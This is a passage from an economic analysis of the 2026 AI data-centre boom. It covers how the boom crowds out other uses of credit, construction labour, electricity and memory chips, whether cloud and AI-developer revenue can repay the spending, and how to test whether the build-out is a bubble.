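On these estimates, AI borrowing costs a new buyer about $160 a year and AI as a whole about $650, out of an increase of about $3,250. A further rise of 5 or 20 basis points from today's rate would add about the same amounts again. Someone who can afford only $2,664 a month could borrow $400,000 at 7.01% but $392,000 at 7.21%. The loss is small for any one buyer, and owners who fixed their rate earlier pay nothing extra, but some buyers who can only just afford a home will drop out.

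Higher interest rates also cost taxpayers money. The CBO estimates that each lasting rise of 0.1 percentage points adds $379 billion to the government's interest bill over ten years, so a rise of 0.2 points would add about $760 billion. If most of the increase comes from faster growth, as ING believes, higher tax revenue would cover some of that cost. The part caused by competition for savings would bring in no extra revenue unless the data centres make the economy more productive.

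## Competition for builders, electricity and chips

AI investment can displace other projects even when it doesn't affect interest rates, because AI companies can outbid them for resources whose supply takes years to expand. AI companies buy large amounts of three such resources: construction work, electricity and memory chips.

Crowding out shows up as higher prices combined with smaller purchases by other buyers. If prices rise but other buyers purchase as much as before, they pay more for the same goods. In both cases, the effect fades as higher prices attract more electricians, power plants and chip factories.

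### Builders

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs published an estimate on 1 December 2026 that employment in the construction trades that work on data centres was about 319,000 jobs above trend. That is about 4% of the roughly 8 million payroll jobs in American construction. The figure had been 212,000 in June, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

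Lichtenberg cautions that Goldman's figure is not a headcount. Goldman measures the data centre trades against construction employment more broadly, so workers who switch from one to the other can count more than once. Suppose 2 million people work in the data centre trades and 6 million in the rest of construction, and neither group would otherwise have grown. If 100,000 people move from the second group to the first, the data centre trades grow by 5% and the rest of construction shrinks by 1.7%. The gap of 6.7 percentage points is equivalent to about 133,000 jobs "above trend" in the data centre trades, although total construction employment has not changed.

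Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, finds that essentially all of this year's net growth in construction and manufacturing jobs is in four industries that serve data centres and utilities: non-residential building, civil engineering, electrical equipment manufacturing, and specialist contractors who do wiring, plumbing and similar work on non-residential sites.

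If the remaining industries, including housebuilding, neither gained nor lost many jobs overall, data centres have not caused a large net loss of workers there. But the non-residential contractors that wire data centres also wire offices, warehouses and factories, where construction has fallen sharply. An electrician who moves from an office tower to a data centre stays in the same industry in the statistics. This is the easiest move because the skills are the same, so offices and factories have probably lost more workers to data centres than housing has.

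The evidence is mixed on whether data centres took these workers or the other work declined first. Goldman found higher profit margins on data centres, and Alvarez and colleagues found higher wages near them, which suggests that data centres drew workers away. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers, though deportations have also reduced the supply.

Job openings also give little sign of a national shortage of construction workers. They fell in August 2026, even though data centre construction was up 46% in a year, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026). Half of metropolitan areas added construction jobs in the year covered by the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Atlanta lost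 the most, although it is one of the country's largest data centre markets. Weak demand for other buildings therefore seems to have freed many of the workers for data centres, though there are real shortages in particular trades and places.

By a rough calculation, the country could have lost at most about $80 billion of other building a year this way, a third of the $230 billion gap in Furman's figures. Americans spend a little over $2 trillion a year on construction, or about $250,000 for each construction job on a payroll, and $80 billion would be the loss if all 319,000 workers would otherwise have been busy on other projects. Goldman's estimate of $50 billion for every kind of displacement implies that many of them would not have been busy on other projects.

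Construction workers become available again when a project ends, because a finished data centre employs only a few dozen to a few hundred people. Hiring them also displaces less other work as the wider job market weakens. In November, non-residential specialist contractors added 8,800 jobs while total American payrolls shrank.

### Why a large customer can raise or lower electricity bills

Electricity differs from construction because a new buyer can make it cheaper for everyone else. An electricity bill covers energy costs, mainly fuel, and the fixed costs of power stations, lines and substations. Extra demand raises energy costs, because grid operators have to use less efficient power stations. But fixed costs barely change until the grid runs out of spare capacity, and a new customer helps pay them.

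Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). A data centre then buys another 500 million kWh.

| | Fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Energy cost per kWh | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1 billion kWh | 10 cents | 5 cents | 15 cents |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1.5 billion kWh | 6.7 cents | 5 cents | 11.7 cents |
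| Data centre needs new plants and lines | $180 million | 1.5 billion kWh | 12 cents | 6 cents | 18 cents |

The same data centre cuts everyone's electricity price by a fifth in one case and raises it by a fifth in the other. According to ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer from an association of grid specialists, existing customers' rates generally fall if a new customer pays more than the new infrastructure costs, and rise if it pays less. A new customer can also raise market prices where supply is already tight.

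### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Two recent studies disagree about whether data centres have raised or lowered household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds that data centres lowered prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three economists work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

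Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would distort a simple comparison of prices. The study therefore predicts data centre locations from older geography, as Alvarez and colleagues do. It uses the length of each state's roads in the 1947 interstate highway plan, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways. It also adjusts for population and state GDP, which highways affect too. It finds that doubling a state's data centre capacity cut household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%.

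The effect was half as large in 2019–24. The study also estimates that data centres cut the average household's rate by 6% over those years, but that figure uses the larger effect from the full decade. Using the 2019–24 effect gives a cut of about 3%.

Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026) find the opposite for the AI boom in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research. They compare the territories of individual utilities instead of whole states. Their shift-share design combines a national trend, the surge in data centre investment, with a local characteristic, the amount of fibre-optic cable each territory had before the boom. Territories with more fibre should have attracted more of the investment. If household electricity prices there also rose faster, data centres are a likely cause, provided nothing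 else was raising prices in well-connected places.

An extra ten data centres in a territory, one standard deviation in the data, raised electricity prices by 13%, and a single hyperscale site raised them by 4%. On a $150 monthly household bill, those increases are about $20 and $6. Prices rose more for households than for businesses. One likely reason is that large businesses can negotiate contracts or choose where to locate, while most households cannot. The extra demand for power seems to be an important cause of the increases, and suggestive evidence indicates that grid spending also contributes. Non-profit utilities, surplus energy and competition among retailers may limit the price increases.

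The studies can both be right because they cover different conditions. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024 and include years when many grids had spare capacity. Their state-wide averages can also hide a price rise around a single cluster of data centres. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and the effect they find shrinks in later years, which fits that warning. Scalera and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to 2026, although the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

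Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, report that household electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast in 2025. Their review, which had support from Google's charitable arm, attributes the increases to a mix of regional causes, including storm and wildfire costs, ageing equipment, gas prices and rising demand. From 2019 to 2025, inflation-adjusted prices fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada, which all host large data centres.

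Wholesale prices, which utilities and retailers pay to generators, respond faster. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, modelled American power plants hour by hour, with and without data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, and by much more near large clusters. By 2028 the increase could be 20% with moderate building, or 50% if developers complete their plans and use the sites heavily. The model includes only short-run costs, so it leaves out the savings from sharing fixed costs.

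PJM, the largest American grid, includes Virginia's data centre cluster. Its wholesale electricity price rose by 76% in a year, from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour, according to an article from the LSE. But a rise in market prices does not measure AI's effect. For data centres to explain all of this one, their effect would have to be many times larger than the national effect that Kay and colleagues found.

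The most detailed forecast for household bills is for Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the effect of building all 371 announced projects, which would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household costs from May to October would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh depending on which year's weather is used.

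Only a third of the increase pays for transmission lines. The rest comes from higher wholesale prices, which households would pay even if data centres covered the whole cost of their own grid connections. If developers could put gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents. If three quarters of the announced capacity were cancelled, wholesale prices would still rise by 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of it were built.

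In July the White House expanded its voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which large data centre operators are supposed to pay for the power plants and grid equipment they need, according to HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks*. The Texas results suggest that the promise to pay for power plants matters more to households than the one to pay for grid equipment, as long as the plants open when the data centres do.

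Higher electricity prices reduce use only slightly, because households need electricity. Watten and colleagues cite estimates that a 10% price rise cuts use by only about 1% in the short run. Most of the extra cost is therefore a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power plants, who sell the same electricity at a higher price. Households then spend less on other things. HEC Paris estimates that losses outside the data centre sector would be below 0.1% of GDP, or about $33 billion a year, even if no new generating capacity is added. Two thirds of those losses would fall on Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas.

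There is less evidence from other countries. In Ireland, where data centres use an unusually large share of electricity, CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026) estimates that they cost the average household €360 over 2015–23, or about €40 a year. Friends of the Earth Ireland and another campaign group commissioned the report.

### Waiting for a grid connection

Long waits can displace projects that higher prices would not. A factory owner may accept a 10% higher electricity price but abandon the project if the utility cannot connect the site until 2031.

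The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about a quarter of the electricity the United States uses today. AI sites account for three quarters of the projected growth. The agency's previous projection was 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

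According to the November outlook, delayed grid connections and scarce power equipment limit this growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That is about twice the capacity of all power stations in the United States combined. The queue includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, and developers often apply in several places for one project, so the total overstates the real demand.

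New power plants seem to follow data centres after a delay, although the evidence is weak. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Yutong Ma, 2026) compares American counties before and after their first data centre. Generating capacity hardly changed for two years and then jumped in the third, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. In the Northeast, more data centre space was associated with less new capacity.

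### Memory chips

AI has displaced other buyers most clearly in the market for memory chips. A GPU calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers stack layers of memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory takes up capacity in factories that also make memory for phones and laptops, and each gigabyte uses roughly three times as much silicon. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory.

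Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's working memory. They had cut investment after prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, so they had little room to expand when AI orders surged. AI companies then reserved supply, and such agreements and locked-in orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

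IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to each fall by about 14% and fall further in 2027. If so, buyers will spend about 11% more in total (1.29 × 0.86 = 1.11) on about 14% fewer phones in 2026.

The rise in the average phone price overstates the increase for any particular phone, because cheap models are disappearing. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and the people who buy cheap phones are the least able to pay more. Many of them live in poorer countries and will keep an old phone or go without.

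American computer prices show the same pressure. Baker found them rising at an annual rate of 13.1%, and official statistics adjust these prices for performance, so computers are getting more expensive even after accounting for their greater speed. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reported in May that memory prices had risen substantially and that this was raising costs for buyers of consumer electronics. Tariffs also raise American computer prices, but they can't explain a worldwide fall in phone sales.

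These losses only partly support the critics' claim about lost investment, because some of them are lost consumption, such as phones that families do not buy. Laptops that companies do not buy are lost investment, as are machine tools that go unmade because their makers cannot afford the chips.

### How long the shortages should last

| Input | What would add supply | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | New factories | Two to three years to build and equip one |
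| Electricity | New gas plants | Up to seven years for a turbine |
| Grid connections | New rules for using existing lines | Possible within a few years |
| Grid connections | New long-distance lines | Often ten years or more |
| Electricians | New apprentices | Four to five years |
| Electricians | Workers from finished data centres | As soon as AI building slows |

The memory shortage should ease first, though probably not before 2028, because IDC expects sales of phones and PCs to fall again in 2027. Electricity will take longer. Watten and colleagues cite a 2025 S&P Global report that the wait for a gas turbine can be as long as seven years, so a utility that ordered one then might not receive it until 2032. Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build but still need a grid connection. The IEA thinks that better equipment on existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let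 up to 1,600 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect join the grid in the near term.

All these dates depend on demand no longer growing faster than supply. Goldman expects AI investment to keep growing faster than the economy until at least 2028, and some of the new capacity will go straight to AI companies. Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because a power plant lasts for decades and other customers could be left paying for it if AI demand disappoints. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought guarantees from large new customers, such as minimum bills or long-term contracts, to reduce that risk.

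Building power plants to ease the electricity shortage can also worsen the shortage of electricians, since the plants would need many of the same workers that data centres, offices and factories already compete to hire. HEC Paris estimates that meeting all the projected electricity demand from American data centres with new plants would take $300 billion to $800 billion of investment.

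## Whether revenue can repay the spending

Even if AI data centres displace other investment, they may still earn enough to repay their owners. A campus does so if its yearly revenue covers its costs:

revenue needed per year = depreciation + required return on capital + running costs

Depreciation, the year's share of the purchase price, and the required return together make up the capital charge. Electricity is the main running cost.

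### What one campus must earn

The one-gigawatt campus costed earlier has $28 billion of computing equipment and $13 billion of buildings and power supply. Suppose the owner writes off the buildings and power supply over 20 years and the funders want a return of 8% a year. At full power, the campus uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.61 billion at $70 each.

| Yearly cost, $ billion | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
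|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | 9.33 | 5.60 | 4.67 |
| Depreciation of buildings and power supply | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 8% return on $41 billion | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Electricity | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Revenue needed | 13.87 | 10.14 | 9.21 |

The campus therefore needs about $10 billion a year if its equipment lasts five years and about $14 billion if it lasts three, a difference of $3.7 billion. The equipment's life matters far more than the other assumptions. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.6 billion a year, and raising the required return from 8% to 9% would add $0.4 billion.

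These figures are for the first year. The required return shrinks as the owner writes down the equipment, because less money is tied up. An owner who collected the same sum every year, as a mortgage lender does, would need $8.9 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $12.8 billion if it lasts three. The first-year figures are more realistic if rents fall as chips age, because the owner then has to earn more at the start.

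The sum can also be expressed as an hourly rental price per GPU. The campus would hold about 5,850 racks of 72 GPUs, or 421,000 GPUs. If customers rented every GPU for every hour of the year, the price would have to be $2.75 with five-year equipment and $3.76 with three-year equipment. If they rented only 70% of the hours, it would have to be $3.93 with five-year equipment and $5.37 with three-year equipment.

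The calculation leaves out the owner's staff, repairs and taxes, and the interest that builds up during construction. It also covers only the campus owner's costs, while an AI developer that rents the campus has to pay its own staff and researchers and make a profit. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much that adds. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), so its customers paid about $2.08 for each dollar of computing. At that ratio, a campus that needs $10 billion a year from its tenant needs about $21 billion a year from the tenant's customers.

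### How long chips keep earning

Companies have lengthened the period over which they write off servers. Alphabet and Microsoft used three or four years in 2020, and both later moved to six. But in January 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, criticised these depreciation schedules in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years, so companies buying its chips should not assume longer useful lives. He estimated that hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion over 2026–28, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

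Spending has since grown, so the same criticism now applies to a larger sum. If 60% of the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 goes on servers and networking, writing that equipment off over three years instead of six would add $73 billion a year to their costs, from that year's purchases alone.

But a new chip does not make the old one worthless. Electricity for each GPU in the campus above costs about 17 cents an hour, including cooling. The owner will keep renting it out as long as the price is comfortably above that, even after a 90% fall. Nvidia told critics that customers were still making heavy use of its A100 chips, which came out in 2020. That shows the chips last, but a six-year schedule also assumes that they keep earning nearly as much as when they were new. To return 8%, a $100 server written off evenly over six years has to earn $24.67 in its first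 year and $22 in its third, only 11% less.

Rental prices are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. In June 2025 Amazon cut its list price for renting Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, by 44%. A fall of that size in two years is too steep for a six-year depreciation schedule, though the earlier price reflected a severe shortage and large customers rarely pay list prices. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in November 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, it rented them out again at 95% of the original price. That fits a six-year schedule well, but CoreWeave has an interest in defending the schedule because it uses one itself.

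In 2026 the shortage of computing supported the price of older chips. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, according to an extract from SpaceX's prospectus posted by Willison (2026). The first Colossus opened in 2024 with H100s, so chips of that age still have a large buyer, although the contract gives no separate price for them.

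A six-year chip life is therefore plausible while customers want more computing than companies can supply. If supply catches up, customers can choose newer chips that do more work per dollar, and rents on the old ones will fall. A company that cannot get more power for a data centre may also retire chips early, replacing ones that still earn money with new ones that earn more from the same megawatts.

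### Cloud profits in 2026

Cloud businesses rent computing to other companies, so their accounts are the most direct evidence of whether anyone is paying for the data centres.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating income | Operating income a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

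The AWS figures come from Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) and the Google figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

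Operating income is what remains after running costs and depreciation, so it can be compared with the return funders want. Amazon's cash flow figures imply that it spent $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025. Over the following year, AWS's quarterly operating income rose by $6.4 billion, or about $26 billion a year. That is 22% of the $116 billion, far above the 8% funders want, even though some of the money went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AWS.

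The 22% also overstates the return because some of the extra income came from older equipment and ordinary cloud services. The figure depends on the depreciation schedule too. If $60 billion of the spending went on servers that last three years instead of five, depreciation would be $8 billion a year higher and the return would drop to 15%.

The next year is a harder test, because Amazon spent $211 billion in the year to September 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by 40% in each of the next two years. At the present profit margin, one year of that growth would add about $28 billion of operating income, a return of 13% or 14% on the $211 billion. If servers make up the same share of spending and last three years, the return would be below 7%, less than funders want.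 On this forecast, Amazon's newest spending will therefore pay off if chips last five years, but probably not if they last three.

Alphabet's case is similar. Google Cloud's annualised operating income has risen by $30 billion over the past year, enough for an 8% return on nine one-gigawatt campuses. But most of the servers Alphabet bought in 2026 have run for only a few months or not at all, so its accounts include little of their depreciation. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion of its third-quarter capex on servers and networking. A full year of purchases at that pace adds $22 billion to annual depreciation on its six-year schedule, and would add $45 billion on a three-year one.

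Alphabet's net income is a poor guide to whether revenue can repay the spending. It fell by 24% in the third quarter, mainly because shares that Alphabet owns in other companies lost value, while operating income rose by 30%. Amazon's profits a year earlier included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, unrelated to renting out computers.

Revenue from AI can also replace revenue that a company already had. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Search grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and that some investors fear AI is taking business from it. Any advertising revenue that Search loses to chatbots should be subtracted from the return on Alphabet's data centres. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that AI has increased the number of searches.

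### Backlogs and commitments

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed customer contracts it has not yet fulfilled. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion at the end of September, compared with its $924 billion of purchase commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

Comparing the two totals directly would make Alphabet's finances look worse than they are. Some of the chips, servers and video rights it has agreed to buy are for Search and YouTube, whose advertising income never appears in a backlog. Alphabet also expects to sign more cloud customers before the later commitments fall due. The comparison does show that its signed customer contracts do not yet cover everything it has agreed to buy.

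A backlog is also only as reliable as its customers, and a few AI developers make up much of the total. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. If all of that is in Alphabet's backlog, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of it. At the end of 2025 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Alphabet partly owns.

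### Free cash flow

The dispute over chip lives does not affect free cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital expenditure. A company pays for a server once, however it later spreads the cost in its accounts. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

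| Company | Period | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2025 | +$14.8 billion |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | Second quarter 2026 | −$5.9 billion |
| Alphabet | Third quarter 2026 | −$9.1 billion |

Alphabet's capex was 121% of the cash its business generated in the third quarter, and the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Part of the shortfall was unusual, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capex of the five largest hyperscalers to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

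The spending can be profitable even when free cash flow is negative, because free cash flow counts the whole cost of a building in the year of purchase. Any company that expands fast enough will report negative free cash flow, however good its projects. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by 29% over the year to $168 billion. If it grew as fast again and capital spending stayed at $211 billion, free cash flow would be positive within a year, but Amazon plans to spend considerably more.

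Free cash flow is better evidence of how exposed the companies are. A hyperscaler that pays for data centres out of its profits can stop if demand disappoints and lose only its own money, but one that depends on lenders and new shareholders needs them to stay confident. The European Central Bank found in November that free cash flow had turned negative this year for most American hyperscalers, but that their earnings had so far broadly matched expectations (cited in Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

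### What AI developers earn

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. These are the most useful of any large AI developer's for judging whether revenue can repay the spending, because Anthropic sells little besides AI. Most of its revenue comes from charging customers by the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

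| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | not given here |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss came from $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its much larger net losses are even less informative. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

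Anthropic's revenue now covers the cost of its computing, which it did not do a year ago. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the first half of 2026 its business generated $3.9 billion of cash, before $0.5 billion of capital spending.

However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, less than 4% of the total. But competitors are also cutting prices, and cheaper AI can repay the spending on data centres only if customers use correspondingly more of it.

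Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all on computing. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $69.8 billion, slightly more than the company's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace, $68 billion. Nearly half of the total is due before the end of 2030, which works out at roughly $115 billion a year between September 2027 and then. If computing stayed at about half of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $240 billion a year over that period, three and a half times its present pace. It could reduce the bill somewhat, because $213.8 billion of the total is in contracts that it can cancel or that have conditions attached.

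### Counting the same money twice

Adding up the sales of every company in the AI industry counts the same money more than once. Suppose a bank pays a software company $150 for a coding tool. The software company pays Anthropic $100 for the model behind it, Anthropic pays a cloud company $48 for computing, and the cloud company puts $20 of that towards GPUs. Total sales are $318, but only the bank's $150 came from outside the industry.

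Nvidia's sales are evidence that data centre companies are buying chips, but reports often treat them as proof that AI is profitable. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. Data centre companies have to recover the cost of those chips from their own customers, so adding Nvidia's sales to AI revenue counts spending as if it were the income needed to repay it.

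Payments between AI companies can also distort revenue totals. The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX is revenue for SpaceX, but it comes from Anthropic's customers or investors. Adding SpaceX's $15 billion a year to Anthropic's $68 billion counts it twice. Either company can also end the contract with 90 days' notice, so the revenue is less certain than the contract's size suggests. Investors' money should be separated from customers' payments too, because a supplier that funds its own customers, as Nvidia has done, may be getting its own cash back as sales.

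Cloud revenue should be compared with the $10 billion to $14 billion a year that a campus owner needs, and AI developers' revenue from final users with roughly twice that.

### Earlier estimates of the gap

The best-known early estimate of the revenue needed is *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn took Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled them to allow for buildings, power and other equipment, and doubled the result to leave the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. That gave $600 billion of required revenue, against which he credited AI with a generous $100 billion, leaving a $500 billion gap.

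The same calculation with Nvidia's latest quarter gives about $1.85 trillion, so by this method the requirement has tripled. But the method requires one year's revenue to repay chips that last several years. By the campus calculation, the $300 billion of data centres in Cahn's estimate need about $74 billion a year from their tenants, who in turn need about $150 billion a year from final users. Anthropic's revenue is now running at $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Cahn's second doubling has proved about right, since Anthropic's revenue is just over twice what it spends on computing.

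The consultancy Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. It assumed that data centres would cost about $500 billion a year and that companies could sustainably invest a quarter of their revenue. Nobody can check the shortfall until 2030, but the spending assumption was too low, as Goldman's estimate for 2026 is already twice as high. At Bain's ratio, that spending would require about $4 trillion of revenue, far more than AI earns. The ratio covers what companies can fund from their own sales, and hyperscalers have exceeded it by borrowing and selling shares.

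Goldman's figures imply that an average of $1.3 trillion of AI investment was in place during 2026. As a rough test, if that investment needs the same yearly revenue per dollar as the model campus, it would need to earn about $320 billion a year with five-year equipment, or $440 billion with three-year equipment. Goldman attributes all growth in capital spending since 2022 to AI, so the comparable income is all growth in cloud revenue since 2022. At third-quarter rates, AWS and Google Cloud together earn about $200 billion a year more than they did in 2022. Azure has probably added $70 billion to $90 billion, judging by the growth rates Microsoft publishes.

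The total, roughly $280 billion, is nearly nine tenths of the revenue needed if the equipment lasts five years, and less than two thirds if it lasts three. It leaves out Oracle, smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Alphabet and Meta. However, it includes revenue from ordinary cloud services that would have grown anyway, and cloud companies have to pay staff out of it. The estimate is too rough to show whether the owners are making money overall, but it rules out a gap as large as the one Cahn described.

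The annual revenue required will roughly double in 2027 if companies invest the $1.8 trillion that Goldman forecasts. An average of about $2.7 trillion of investment would then be in place. If the equipment lasts five years, companies would need about $670 billion a year in revenue, $350 billion more than in 2026. The three large clouds will add about $250 billion if they keep growing at their latest rates. Other builders and the hyperscalers' own products would have to bring in the remaining $100 billion.

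Much of the extra revenue needed would have to come from Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and has told investors that its Muse models are still very expensive to run. It expects them to be more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to become profitable once sales have grown. Google Cloud's revenue would also have to double again, from a much larger base. If its growth slowed to AWS's 39%, the three clouds would together add only about $175 billion, half of what is needed.

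## Whether the build-out is a bubble

AI companies' shares fell sharply twice in November 2026, and commentators again asked whether the build-out is a bubble. People use the word for three different claims. Shares may cost more than future profits justify, which is a bubble in the strict sense. Companies may be building more capacity than customers will pay for, which is overbuilding. Or the money, workers and power may be going to AI when another available use would benefit society more, which is misallocation.

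| Claim | What to compare | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble in share prices | Share prices and the profits needed to justify them | Profits that stay well below that level |
| Overbuilding | Rents and use of data centres, and the cost of providing them | Idle chips, rents below cost, cancelled leases |
| Misallocation | Social return of AI investment and of the investment it displaced | A lower return on AI |

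### How to test each claim

A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, discounted for the wait and the risk. If profits grow at a steady rate forever, the sum is short:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Investors who want a return of 9% a year from a company whose profits grow by 4% a year should pay 20 times next year's profit. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion in early October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). At 20 times profit, that value required a profit of $285 billion a year, or 62% of Nvidia's annual sales at the pace of its latest quarter. Nvidia kept about 56% of its sales as profit in the financial year to January 2025.

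So even the record price required Nvidia's sales to stay near today's level and then keep growing, but not to multiply. Nvidia's sales are other companies' capital spending, so its shares were fairly priced only if the build-out continued. Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports that the shares had fallen about 34% from the record by 1 December. By the same calculation, the lower price required only 41% of sales.

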